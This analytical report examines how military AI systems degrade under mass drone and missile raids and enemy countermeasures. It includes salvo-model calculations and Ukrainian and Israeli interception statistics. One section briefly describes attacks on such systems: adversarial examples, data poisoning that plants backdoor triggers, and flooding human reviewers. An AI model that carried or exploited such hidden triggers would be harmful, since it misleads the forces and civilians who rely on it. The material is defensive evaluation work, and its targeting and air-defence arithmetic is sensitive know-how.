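# How Military AI Systems Hold Up Against Mass Attacks and Enemy Countermeasures

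## Military AI systems and the two pressures on them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets in images, steer drones over the last part of their flight, help run air defences and turn intelligence into lists of possible strikes. A system that does well in trials may do badly in war, because war puts two pressures on it that trials often leave out. The first is volume. Saturation is the point at which more threats or tasks arrive than the system and its crew can process in the time available. The second is countermeasures, which are anything an enemy does to make the system fail, such as jamming, camouflage, decoys or corrupted data. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions differ from those its builders designed and tested it for, including conditions an enemy creates.

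The two pressures often arrive together. A decoy, a cheap object made to look like a valuable target or a real weapon, deceives a sensor and also adds to the number of objects the system must handle. Saturation pushes crews to leave decisions to the machine, so nobody examines the odd radar track that an experienced operator might have questioned.

### Four kinds of system

Target recognition software takes in images or other sensor data and outputs the position and type of the military objects it finds. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of work on synthetic aperture radar (SAR, which forms images of the ground in any weather, by day or night), divides the job into detection, which picks out the places in a large image where a target may be, and classification, which assigns each of them to a category. An analyst or another program usually acts on the result.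 Modern versions rely on machine learning: engineers adjust a neural network until it labels a large set of example images correctly, instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. The categories can be coarse. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), which tested publicly available models on military scenes, merged cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single vehicle class so that it could include models from civilian work. A model could therefore score well on that task by finding vehicles, without being able to tell a tank from a bus.

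AI terminal guidance steers a weapon, often a small drone, over the last part of its flight. The software takes in a camera image, usually with a target that an operator has marked, and produces steering commands that the flight controls carry out without human input. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) divides such weapons into those that make the final choice of target within limits people set before launch, and those that use autonomy as a fallback when the link to the operator fails. Ukrainian manufacturers market the fallback kind as a way to counter Russian jamming. The software that follows or recognises the target generally uses machine learning, but weapons can select their own targets without it, as anti-radar missiles have done for decades by homing on radar emissions.

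Automated air-defence control takes in radar tracks, classifies them, ranks them by threat and matches them with interceptors. The operator's role depends on the operating mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist whose work on the US Army's Patriot system goes back more than 35 years, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

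Decision-support systems combine intelligence and propose or rank options for people to approve. They date from the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees (Wood et al.); newer ones learn patterns from data. Israel's Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on data such as phone and messaging records, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, while its companion, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The much larger US equivalent is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, another senior Pentagon official, said that Maven replaced the "eight or nine systems" commanders used to consult, and that a commander can now identify a target and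 choose a strike package by clicking on one screen (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven therefore combines learned models, databases and ordinary software, and a failure attributed to it could originate in any of them.

Much of Patriot, and of the Aegis combat system on US Navy warships, uses an older kind of automation, in which programmers wrote the engagement logic as explicit rules instead of training a neural network on examples. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a US anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s that operated almost autonomously because its task was to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, and the rules it borrowed proved "brittle" there because they could not reliably handle unusual situations.

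The evidence should include both learned and rule-based systems, because the combat record of learned systems is short and mostly secret, while rule-based air defences have decades of use and several well-studied failures. Bode (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems that at least sixty states have operated, and the accompanying study, *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined how people and machines interacted in four systems involved in failures. These cases are relevant to newer AI mainly because they show how difficult it is for people to supervise a fast machine that is usually right. They are less useful for predicting what will trigger a failure, since written rules fail in situations their designers did not foresee, while learned models fail on data unlike their training examples. The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to separate. Lockheed Martin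 (2025) says it has used AI tools and techniques in PAC-3, the current Patriot interceptor.

### Where the systems sit in the kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, lists six. *Find* detects a possible target. *Fix* confirms what it is and locates it precisely enough to attack. *Track* follows it continuously, and if the track is lost, the staff may have to return to fix or even find. In the *target* step, the staff choose a weapon, check the no-strike list, the law of war and the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval; this can take longer than any other step. *Engage* confirms that the target is hostile and carries out the attack, and *assess* checks what the attack achieved. Target recognition serves mostly find and fix, terminal guidance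 serves track and engage, and decision support serves find through target. Air-defence control has to complete nearly the whole chain in the short time before a missile lands. A mistake in an early step carries into later steps unless someone catches it. Software that speeds up one step also lengthens the queue at the next.

### Four kinds of volume

Statements that a system can "handle mass" are hard to assess until they specify what there is a mass of.

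The number of incoming weapons an air defence can handle is physically limited by the tracks its radar can hold, the interceptors on its launchers and the seconds available for each shot. Hawley has doubts about automation, but he accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who had to approve each engagement. He says the need to handle such salvos in a sense produced Patriot's automatic mode.

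Target recognition comes under pressure as the number of objects in view grows, because each harmless object is another chance of a false alarm. Even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose that software scans 100,000 objects, of which 20 are missile launchers. If it finds 18 of the launchers and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless objects, it returns about 118 alerts, of which only 15 per cent are launchers.

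The volume of intelligence data puts pressure on decision-support systems. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, according to officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. It would take 12,500 people, each reading a page a minute for eight hours, to keep up. In practice nobody can check what the software passed over, and an omission is much harder to notice than a false alert.

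Targets awaiting approval put pressure on the people who review them. Terrill also reports the officials' claim that US forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of about one every three minutes. That average doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target, because many reviewers can work at the same time and, under US Air Force doctrine, planners prepare scheduled strikes three to four days ahead. Reviewer-hours per target would be far more informative than targets per hour.

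Easing one kind of volume can make another worse. More computing power helps process documents and video, but it can't reload an empty launcher, and it probably increases the number of targets that need approval.

### Five places to attack

An enemy can disrupt the radio link between a weapon and its operator, or the satellite signals the weapon uses to navigate. Jamming drowns out a signal with noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Both are forms of electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to block, deceive or locate an opponent's communications, navigation and sensors. Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its flight without the link, but the drone then depends on its camera.

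An enemy can often reach a system's sensors more easily than the software behind them. Smoke, netting, decoys and radar interference change what the sensors pick up. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, points out that an enemy can make a system misclassify an object by altering the surroundings, without breaking into any network.

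Attacks on the model exploit the way it turns an input into a label. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In a well-known experiment, researchers put markings on a stop sign and the software classified it as a speed-limit sign. How much this matters in war is disputed. The National Academies found that existing research mostly assumes the attacker has unimpeded access to the model, which is unlikely with a protected Air Force system. They also warned that an attack developed on an accessible model may also work on one the attacker can't access.

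Corrupted data cause harm earlier or less noticeably. An enemy who can tamper with training images may plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that activates only when a chosen trigger appears in the field. An enemy can do something similar by staging scenes if a force retrains its models on battlefield sensor data.

The last of the five, and the least studied, is the human reviewer. An enemy can flood a reviewer with plausible alerts or exploit automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A decoy that fools the software may also fool the person looking at the same image, in which case the review adds little protection. The National Academies concluded that the effect of such attacks on people and AI working together "has not been well understood".

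### Distribution shift and misplaced confidence

A machine-learning system can also fail without any enemy action. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) defines distribution shift as a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Some shifts are gradual, caused by dirt on a lens, a changing landscape or an update to a sensor's software. Others are sudden, such as when a unit moves to a new theatre or flies at a new height.

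Networks can fail suddenly because they learn whatever separates their training examples, which may not be the object their designers care about. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles, on which modern networks score about 99 per cent. He blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, in both training and testing. Accuracy was still 73 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, because the ground around a vehicle often revealed its type.

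He then trained a network on 40 types of civilian vehicle in two simple settings and tested it among factories, streets and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent to 22.8 per cent. It rose only to 30.8 per cent when the network used the vehicle alone, so the misleading background explains just part of the loss. Accuracy also fell when the viewing angle changed. Networks that scored 83 to 89 per cent at the angles they had trained on averaged 57 per cent at 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 and 26 per cent at 45. None of these tests involved an attempt to deceive the network. The work is a single-author preprint, and its harder tests use civilian vehicles, so the exact figures should not be applied to any fielded system.

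A drop in accuracy is more dangerous when the software does not signal it, and often it does not. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each category it was trained to recognise, then converts the scores into confidences that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If a model trained only on tanks, trucks and launchers is given a picture of a combine harvester and produces raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, its confidence in "tank" is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹), or about 98 per cent. This figure only compares the three categories with one another, because the calculation sets aside no share for "none of these".

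*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 news report, describes a similar case in a US Air Force experiment. The software was trained on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then given data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the software was right about 25 per cent of the time and 90 per cent confident. This is an official's spoken summary, and the sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed at once, so it cannot show which change lowered the accuracy.

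Averaging a system's confidence over many cases does not solve the problem. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that error estimates based on confidence are too low under distribution shift. The paper proposes comparing the overall mix of the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in training, which gave better estimates on measured radar data. This method misses errors when the detector mistakes one category for another as often as the reverse, because the totals do not change.

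### Reading the combat evidence

The evidence behind accounts of these systems in combat varies greatly, but the accounts can be roughly ranked by reliability. Official investigations come first, because investigators can read the logs and question the crew. Next is independent field research by people who examine wreckage, interview users or measure performance themselves. Anonymous officials rank lower because, although they may know a great deal, outsiders cannot check what they say. Claims by belligerents and vendors come last. Laboratory experiments are outside this ranking because they can show how a failure works but not how often it happens in war.

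Wood and colleagues note that most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel describes Gospel as little more than a spreadsheet, but it is a party to the conflict. A vendor's figure may be true but of little use to a buyer. The South Korean maker of the Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues calculated would be 9.25 hours of footage at film speed or 3.7 hours at computer speed. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary more than consecutive frames of film, but the number of images is very little evidence of reliability.

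Repeating a claim adds no evidence for it and sometimes changes it. A 2026 article in Air Force Times says Simpson's 25 per cent figure occurred "in real conditions", but the original report described a test of experimental software.

The ranking of a source determines how far to believe an account. Three further questions help to show what the account is evidence of: what the AI or automation did, what else failed, and what would have happened without the automation. For example, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18 in 2003. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the automation treated it as real. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but he did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Training and command had also taught the crews to trust the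 system. Without automatic mode, an operator would have had to authorise the shot, which might have saved the aircraft, although the operator would have seen the same false track. A purely manual Patriot would also have been of little use against real ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for step-by-step human control. The case also shows that official inquiries can be affected by hindsight, as Hawley thinks the Army's board was when it recommended a reprimand for the officer.

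The third question applies to successes as well. The CSIS explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck on the first day of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before Maven. Aircraft, munitions and years of earlier target planning also contributed to that number, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that it is unclear how and to what extent US forces used Maven in the war. Assigning blame requires the same care. For the strike on a school at Minab, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points to ageing target databases and a missed note.

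### The order of the checks

The discussion below starts with interceptor numbers, because a shortage can decide the outcome however good the software is. It then covers attacks on the system itself, beginning with the radio link and ending with the people and records behind it.

1. Compare the number of incoming weapons with what the defence can track and shoot at in the time it has.
2. Check whether it can tell friend from enemy when the sky is crowded.
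3. Cut or falsify the radio link and satellite navigation, and see whether guidance still works.
4. Try target recognition against camouflage and decoys, and in places and at angles missing from its training data.
5. Establish who could reach the model or its data, and what they could change.
6. Measure the time reviewers have for each target, and how often they reject one.
7. Find out when someone last verified the target data.
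8. Before fielding, test the whole system with its crew under volume and countermeasures at once. Afterwards keep measuring, and restrict its use to the conditions in which it has been reliable.

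## Calculating when numbers overwhelm an air defence

An air defence's saturation point depends mainly on a few physical quantities, so simple arithmetic gives a useful first estimate even when the software is secret. Analysts usually express the result as a leak rate, the share of attacking weapons that get through.

### The limits, in the order an attack meets them

The calculation starts with detection range because it largely determines the warning time. A battery can shoot only from when a target comes within reach until it passes the last point where an interceptor could catch it. Suppose a battery can first engage drones at 10 kilometres and has to stop at one kilometre. A propeller drone flying at 180 km/h covers the nine kilometres between in 180 seconds, and a jet drone three times as fast covers them in 60. Flying low shortens this window further because hills and the curve of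 the earth hide the drone from a ground radar. Any time the crew spends identifying the object also reduces the time left to shoot.

The next limit is the number of tracks the radar and its computer can hold. Beyond that number, the system drops objects or never starts following them, and the crew can't assign an interceptor to an object that isn't on their screen. Decoys, birds and friendly aircraft all take up tracks.

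A defence can also guide only a limited number of interceptors at once. Each simultaneous engagement needs a channel, which is the equipment or person that guides one interceptor to one target. In a missile battery, the channel may be a radar beam or a data link, and for a manually flown interceptor drone it is the pilot.

Time per engagement runs from the choice of a target until the crew knows whether the shot worked. It includes decision time and the interceptor's flight time, and software can do little to shorten the flight.

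Kill probability is the chance that one shot destroys its target. If it is 0.8, the chance that two shots both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. This assumes the misses are independent, which is often optimistic, because a sharp turn or a jammer that defeats the first interceptor may well defeat the second.

The last factors in the calculation are interceptor stock and reload time. If reloading takes longer than the raid, a battery can fire only the interceptors already on its launchers. Attackers can exploit this by sending several waves, because a battery that copes with the first may have empty launchers when the second arrives. Russian attacks on critical infrastructure in December 2025 often came in several consecutive waves, according to an air war monitor co-published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation.

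### Hughes's salvo model

The standard way to set attackers against defenders comes from naval warfare. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, modelled two fleets that each fire a single burst of missiles, or salvo, at the other. For fleet A firing at fleet B, his equation is:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) ÷ b₁

Here A and B are the numbers of ships on each side, and α is the number of well-aimed missiles that each A ship fires. Each B ship can destroy b₃ incoming missiles, and it takes b₁ hits to put one B ship out of action. The result, ΔB, is the number of B ships that the salvo disables, which can't be less than zero or more than B. A matching equation covers B's fire at A.

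The subtraction in the brackets produces a sharp threshold, beyond which every extra missile gets through. Suppose three ships fire eight missiles each at two defenders, and each defender can destroy ten. Of the 24 missiles, four get through, and if two hits disable a ship, the defenders lose both ships. If each defender could destroy 12 missiles, 20 per cent more, they would lose nothing. Hughes concluded that, in general, outcomes become less stable as striking power grows relative to a force's ability to survive.

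When drones attack a city or an air base, only the terms in brackets matter, because the drones do not return and nobody fires at the launch site in the same exchange. The number of drones that get through is the number that arrive minus the number the defence can destroy.

The model is better for comparing defences than for predicting battles. Its basic form leaves out weapon range and scouting, and it assumes that defenders always distribute their fire perfectly. Hughes also cited T. R. Beall's check of simple equations against historical battles. The equations reproduced a battle when Beall entered what had actually happened, including hit probabilities that were often unexpectedly low. Without those inputs, no model, however complex, could reproduce it. *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (Armstrong, 2005) replaced the fixed quantities with random ones, so the same salvo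 can have different outcomes. This matters most near the threshold, where a defence whose average capacity exactly matches the raid will still sometimes let weapons through.

### A capacity formula and a worked example

The salvo model needs a figure for how many weapons a defence can destroy, and the limits above supply it:

shots = channels × (window ÷ time per engagement)

The division rounds down to whole engagements, and the total can't exceed the number of interceptors ready to fire. Multiplying shots by kill probability gives the most weapons the defence can expect to destroy.

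A hypothetical battery has six channels, each engagement takes 30 seconds, and the window lasts 180 seconds. Each channel can fire six times, for a total of 36 shots. Each shot has a kill probability of 0.8, so the expected number of kills is at most 28.8. With 28.8 kills, the salvo model predicts that 1.2 of 30 attacking drones get through.

The battery will do that well only if it aims every shot at a drone that is still flying. If its crew follow a common precaution and fire two interceptors at each target, the 36 shots cover only 18 drones, of which 0.7 survive on average. The other 12 are not fired at, so about 12.7 get through. Firing one shot at each drone works much better, using 30 interceptors and leaving six survivors on average. If exactly six survive and the battery can fire its six spare interceptors at them, an average of 1.2 get through. Sometimes more than six survive and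 there aren't enough spare shots, so the overall average is about 1.8.

If the attacker also adds 30 unarmed decoys that the battery can't tell from the real drones, the battery has 36 shots for 60 objects. On average, 18 shots go to real drones and 14.4 of those succeed, so about 15.6 of the 30 real drones, more than half, get through.

| Raid and defence | Interceptors fired | Real drones getting through, on average |
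|---|---|---|
| 30 drones, two shots each until the shots run out | 36 | 12.7 |
| 30 drones, one shot each | 30 | 6 |
| 30 drones, one shot each, then six spare shots at survivors | 36 | 1.2 if exactly six survive; about 1.8 over many raids |
| 30 drones and 30 identical-looking decoys | 36 | 15.6 |
| The same mixed raid, 20 seconds per engagement | 54 | 8.4 |
| The same mixed raid, 30 seconds, imperfect sorting of decoys | 33 | 8.4 |
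| 30 drones, but only 24 interceptors ready | 24 | 10.8 |
| 30 jet drones, 60-second window | 12 | 20.4 |

### Which terms software can change

Automation has its clearest advantage in allocating shots. The radar and the 36 interceptors are the same in both cases, so the gap between 12.7 and 1.8 comes entirely from where each shot goes. To close it, the battery has to detect within seconds which drones survived and fire again before they pass. A computer does this better than a crew with a crowded screen, and it needs only written rules like Patriot's.

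Sorting out decoys can stop as many real drones as firing faster, while using far fewer interceptors. Suppose software recognises 90 per cent of the real drones and mistakes 20 per cent of the decoys for real ones. The battery then fires at 27 real drones and six decoys, and 8.4 real drones get through. If the battery instead does no sorting but cuts the time per engagement from 30 to 20 seconds, it has time for 54 shots. The same 8.4 real drones get through, but the battery uses 54 interceptors instead of 33.

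Three of the 8.4 drones get through because the sorting software misclassified them as decoys and nobody shot at them. Wasting an interceptor is usually a smaller loss than letting a warhead hit a power station, so a commander with plenty of interceptors might reasonably shoot at everything. Relying on the software becomes easier to justify as interceptors run low.

Better guidance can also raise the kill probability. If a defence fires once at each of 30 drones, raising the probability from 0.8 to 0.9 would cut the number of survivors from six to three. One pilot may also be able to manage several interceptor drones at once if software takes over the last part of each flight, which in effect adds channels.

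Software can't put more interceptors on the launchers or load them faster. With 24 interceptors ready, the battery lets through an average of 10.8 of 30 drones whether an engagement takes 30 seconds or 20. The faster system runs out of interceptors after 80 seconds instead of 120.

### Russian raids on Ukraine

Russia has sent raids large enough to test all of these limits. British Defence Intelligence judged that Russia almost certainly aims to saturate Ukraine's defences, according to Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 8 November 2025* (2025). It estimated about 5,300 drone launches in October 2025, with peaks of roughly 400 to 650 in a night. Russia mainly uses the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes, and builds its own versions under the name Geran.

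Many of the drones are decoys. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) classes 3,065 of that month's 5,131 drones as strike drones and the rest, about 40 per cent, as decoys. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) found a similar proportion early in 2026, counting 4,442 drones in January and 5,059 in February, about 63 per cent of them Shaheds. Most of the others were Gerberas, which Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* prices at $2,000 to $3,000 each, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed. In the worked example, a raid with this mix would include about 18 decoys alongside the 30 real drones, and 12 of the real ones would get through if the defence fired once at each drone.

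The monthly figures below come from three counts. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) covers July and gives launch figures for June. *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) gives the Ukrainian General Staff's figures for October. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a tally by a pseudonymous analyst, covers November and lists raids of 96 to 707 drones. It also counts at least 159 missiles launched and at least 194 shot down, which can't both be right, so its drone figures warrant some caution too.

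| Period | Drones launched | Share stopped | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation, decoys included |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | Welsch, decoys included |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | Welsch, decoys included |
| October 2026 | 6,473 | 75% | Armed Forces of Ukraine, Shahed types only |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 82.3% | Owl Insight, night raids |

Raid size alone does not determine the leak rate, and in the summer of 2026 the biggest raids did not have the highest rates. According to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Ukraine stopped between 93 and 96 per cent of the drones in the major raids of 15 June and 2 and 6 July, which was better than its average for June. On the night of 28 to 29 November, by contrast, Russia sent only 140 drones, and Ukraine had confirmed stopping 101 (72 per cent) by morning, with several still in the air (UA.News'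 *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026)).

This doesn't refute the salvo model, which describes one defended place at one time. A national raid lasts for hours and crosses areas defended by many batteries and mobile crews, and large raids probably target the cities with the strongest defences. Thirty drones converging on a single substation could saturate its defenders even on a night when few drones get through nationally. Leak rates for individual sites would be a much better test, but Ukraine has an obvious reason not to publish them.

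The drones' speed had a much clearer effect. In October Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of conventional Shaheds but only 66 per cent of jet-powered ones. In the week of 22 to 28 November, it stopped 91 per cent of propeller Shaheds and decoys combined and 77.4 per cent of jets, according to General Staff figures reported in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Vivdych (2026) calculated in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that 255 jets got past the defences that week, compared with roughly 70 other drones. On the night of the 140-drone raid, the defenders stopped 46 of the 47 slower drones and 55 of the 93 jets.

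The capacity formula predicts this direction of change, because a drone flying three times as fast leaves a third of the time to shoot at it. According to Welsch, the jet-powered Geran-4 is about three times as fast as the older Geran-2. Speed may not be the whole explanation, because the Geran-4 also flies much higher and can keep following its target after losing contact with its operator.

### What counts as an interception

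Nearly all of these figures come from the Ukrainian military. The foundation's monitor analyses Air Force reports independently but doesn't make its own count. Ukraine has reasons to show both that its defences work and that it needs more interceptors, so it isn't obvious which way the figures are biased.

The weekly total of nearly 1,600 stopped drones included those neutralised by electronic warfare as well as those shot down. When jamming sends a drone off course, the drone misses its target without the defenders using an interceptor. A leak rate based on these totals is therefore a poor guide to how many missiles or interceptor drones the defenders used.

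Counting decoys also changes the success rate. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet Shaheds and a combined 4,455 ordinary Shaheds and decoys (Gerberas and Parodiyas). The General Staff counted 4,859 Shaheds of all types destroyed. If both used the same records, about 2,170 of the 4,455 were Shaheds and nearly 2,300 were decoys. Including the decoys would raise October's success rate from 75 per cent to as much as 82 per cent, although no more Shaheds would have been stopped. The ministry classes the Gerbera as an attack drone, while the foundation counts it as a decoy, so software that learned to ignore every Gerbera might sometimes ignore a real threat.

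A drone that gets through doesn't always hit something. In June, 571 drones evaded interception, and the monitor counted 485 objects struck. Interception doesn't always prevent damage either. After the November raid, debris fell at 13 places, in addition to the 27 that drones hit.

Counting weapons also ignores how much explosive each one carries. In July Ukraine intercepted 68 per cent of 253 cruise missiles and 28 per cent of 123 ballistic missiles. About 170 missiles got through, compared with some 640 drones, yet Welsch attributes only 28 per cent of that month's destruction to drones. If a defence stopped more cheap drones, the overall share of weapons getting through could fall while damage on the ground increased.

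### Iranian attacks on Israel and the Gulf states

Iran has relied more on ballistic missiles, which give defenders minutes to respond instead of hours. The Israeli military said that it and its allies stopped 99 per cent of the roughly 300 drones and missiles Iran launched in April 2024. In October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles and no slow drones, and more reached the ground than in April. Israel claimed a success rate of about 86 per cent against the more than 500 ballistic missiles Iran fired in June 2025. These figures also come from a belligerent, and they aren't directly comparable with Ukraine's because Israel deliberately doesn't intercept some missiles that it expects to fall on open ground.

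Iranian forces attacked US bases in Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait and Iraq in July 2026, according to 24 Канал's *США впервые сбили "Шахед" дроном-перехватчиком, проверенным в Украине*. US forces intercepted dozens of missiles and drones after the fighting resumed that month, but some got through, and at least four Americans died and almost 100 were injured (InternetUA's *США збили "Шахед" дроном-перехоплювачем, який протестували в Україні* (2026), relaying Business Insider). These accounts count interceptions and casualties but not launches, so the leak rate, the share of weapons that got through, can't be calculated. Russia's defence ministry likewise claims that 15,848 Ukrainian drones were destroyed in November but omits how many flew.

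Interceptor use is a little better documented. Military Times' *Video purportedly shows Ukrainian unit running down Russian Shahed* (2026) reports that earlier in the war the United States fired hundreds of Patriot missiles, which cost more than $3 million each, at Iranian Shaheds. A Shahed costs $30,000 to $50,000, according to the same article, so even at one missile per drone, the defender spent at least 60 times as much as the attacker.

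### What AI-assisted interceptor drones have achieved

Interceptor drones are meant to change that ratio. The best-known AI-assisted model is Merops, a fixed-wing drone about three feet long, made by Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It costs about $15,000 and flies at up to 280 km/h. A small crew launches it and steers it with an Xbox controller, and if jamming cuts the link, it can home in on the target with its own sensors. The drone is useless unless the radar, launcher and ground station that come with it all work. LB.ua's *Сам дрон це лише патрон* ("The drone itself is only a cartridge", 2026), a report from a crew training session, makes the same point in its title.

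Claims about how many drones Merops has downed in Ukraine don't fit together well. Twentyfour Industries, a German company that helps to produce it, says that it has downed more than 4,000 Russian drones. In November 2025 Brigadier General Curtis King of the US Army conservatively put its share at 40 per cent of all Shaheds destroyed in Ukraine. But according to 24 Канал, its total by that month was a little over 1,000. Russia launched 3,065 strike drones in December alone, and if Ukraine stopped about 81 per cent of them, 40 per cent of that month's kills would be about 1,000. King's figure might hold for a particular month or region, but it can't be a share of all the Shaheds destroyed by November.

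Outsiders have little evidence to settle the question. In June a Ukrainian unit posted a night-vision clip of an interceptor closing on a Shahed. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, said he believed it was the first public video of Merops doing this. The clip is unverified, and the unit flies several types of interceptor and didn't say which one it had used. Other footage from that month showed Merops failing to bring down a Russian drone. The manufacturer restricts even photographs of the system. The claims may be true, but they come from a business partner and a general whose army buys the product.

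The US has bought many Merops drones but has a short combat record with them. The Army bought 13,000 in eight days after the war with Iran began in late February, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress in April that they had "protected U.S. troops". Yet the first report of a US combat kill came in July, when an anonymous official told Business Insider that Merops had intercepted at least one Shahed in Kuwait. Driscoll may have meant that the drones had been useful as a reserve. The July report isn't enough to establish a success rate.

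Trials have also had mixed results. Military Times cites a report that a Romanian field test failed in April, which the military attributed to the target's evasive turns.

A buyer should expect more such failures as targets get faster. Merops flies at 280 km/h, so it can't chase down a jet drone flying at three times the speed of a propeller Shahed. It has to start ahead of its target and has little time to correct a mistake.

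Ukrainian interceptors cost even less, at $1,000 to $3,000. General Cherry says its Bullet interceptor destroyed 1,200 Shaheds in the month to late November 2026 (Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026)). That would be about a quarter of the Shaheds Ukraine destroyed in October, which is plausible, though the figure is the manufacturer's own. It includes kills where a pilot steered the final approach as well as those where software did, so it is better evidence that cheap interceptors work than that AI does. The company has also helped to develop a boosted version of the Bullet to catch jet-powered Shaheds.

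The head of an anti-Shahed project at Dignitas, a Ukrainian foundation that trains crews, told LB.ua that companies rushed into the interceptor business in February 2026 and asked his team to test their drones. He said some could not fly properly.

### Automation or stocks

The argument that only automation can answer mass attacks rests on how little time defenders have. When a raid leaves seconds for each decision, requiring a person to approve every shot becomes the tightest limit on the defence, as Hawley concedes for large ballistic salvos. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports a stronger view from Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, who thinks people should begin inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it. Hiatt has a product to sell, but the arithmetic supports part of his case, because six channels that wait an extra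 30 seconds for approval fire half as many shots. Removing that wait increases the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft.

Hiatt also supported the opposing side when he told the same audience that officers on the ground worry less about the cost of each shot than about running out of interceptors. His answer is directed-energy weapons, which disable drones without using up missiles. Automation alone would not bring about that change of weapon.

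Ukraine's ballistic missile defence is the strongest evidence that interceptor stocks matter. Its interception rate fell from an average of 37 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 per cent in April, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation thinks the likely cause was a shortage of Patriot PAC-3 interceptors after heavy use in the Iran war. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia has since shifted production towards ballistic and cruise missiles to exploit the shortage. However, Russian missiles manoeuvre on the way down and now approach more steeply, which lowers the kill probability of each interceptor and could also explain the fall. A lower kill probability also worsens the shortage, because the defence needs more interceptors for every missile it stops.

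Cost matters mostly because it limits how many interceptors a country can stock. The Army's 13,000 Merops interceptors cost about $195 million, which would buy at most 65 Patriot missiles. Merops can't replace Patriots against ballistic missiles, but each Shahed they stop is one fewer target for a Patriot. Even a $15,000 interceptor costs six times as much as a $2,500 Gerbera decoy, which is another reason to want software that can tell decoys from armed drones.

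Cheap interceptors can still be in short supply. The US Army doesn't own the Merops design and can't order it from other factories, so in June it opened a competition for a low-cost interceptor whose design the government would own. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) argues that building autonomous drones in very large numbers would require substitutes for Chinese components, and that no such substitutes exist yet. It also finds that drone autonomy is improving but still needs significant involvement from pilots, so the number of trained crews may also limit how many drones a defender can use.

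Some analysts would rather reduce the number of weapons that arrive. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) recommends sanctions on the components Russia imports, alongside layered defences and a steady resupply of interceptors. Welsch considers destroying missile production the most effective short-term answer to ballistic missiles.

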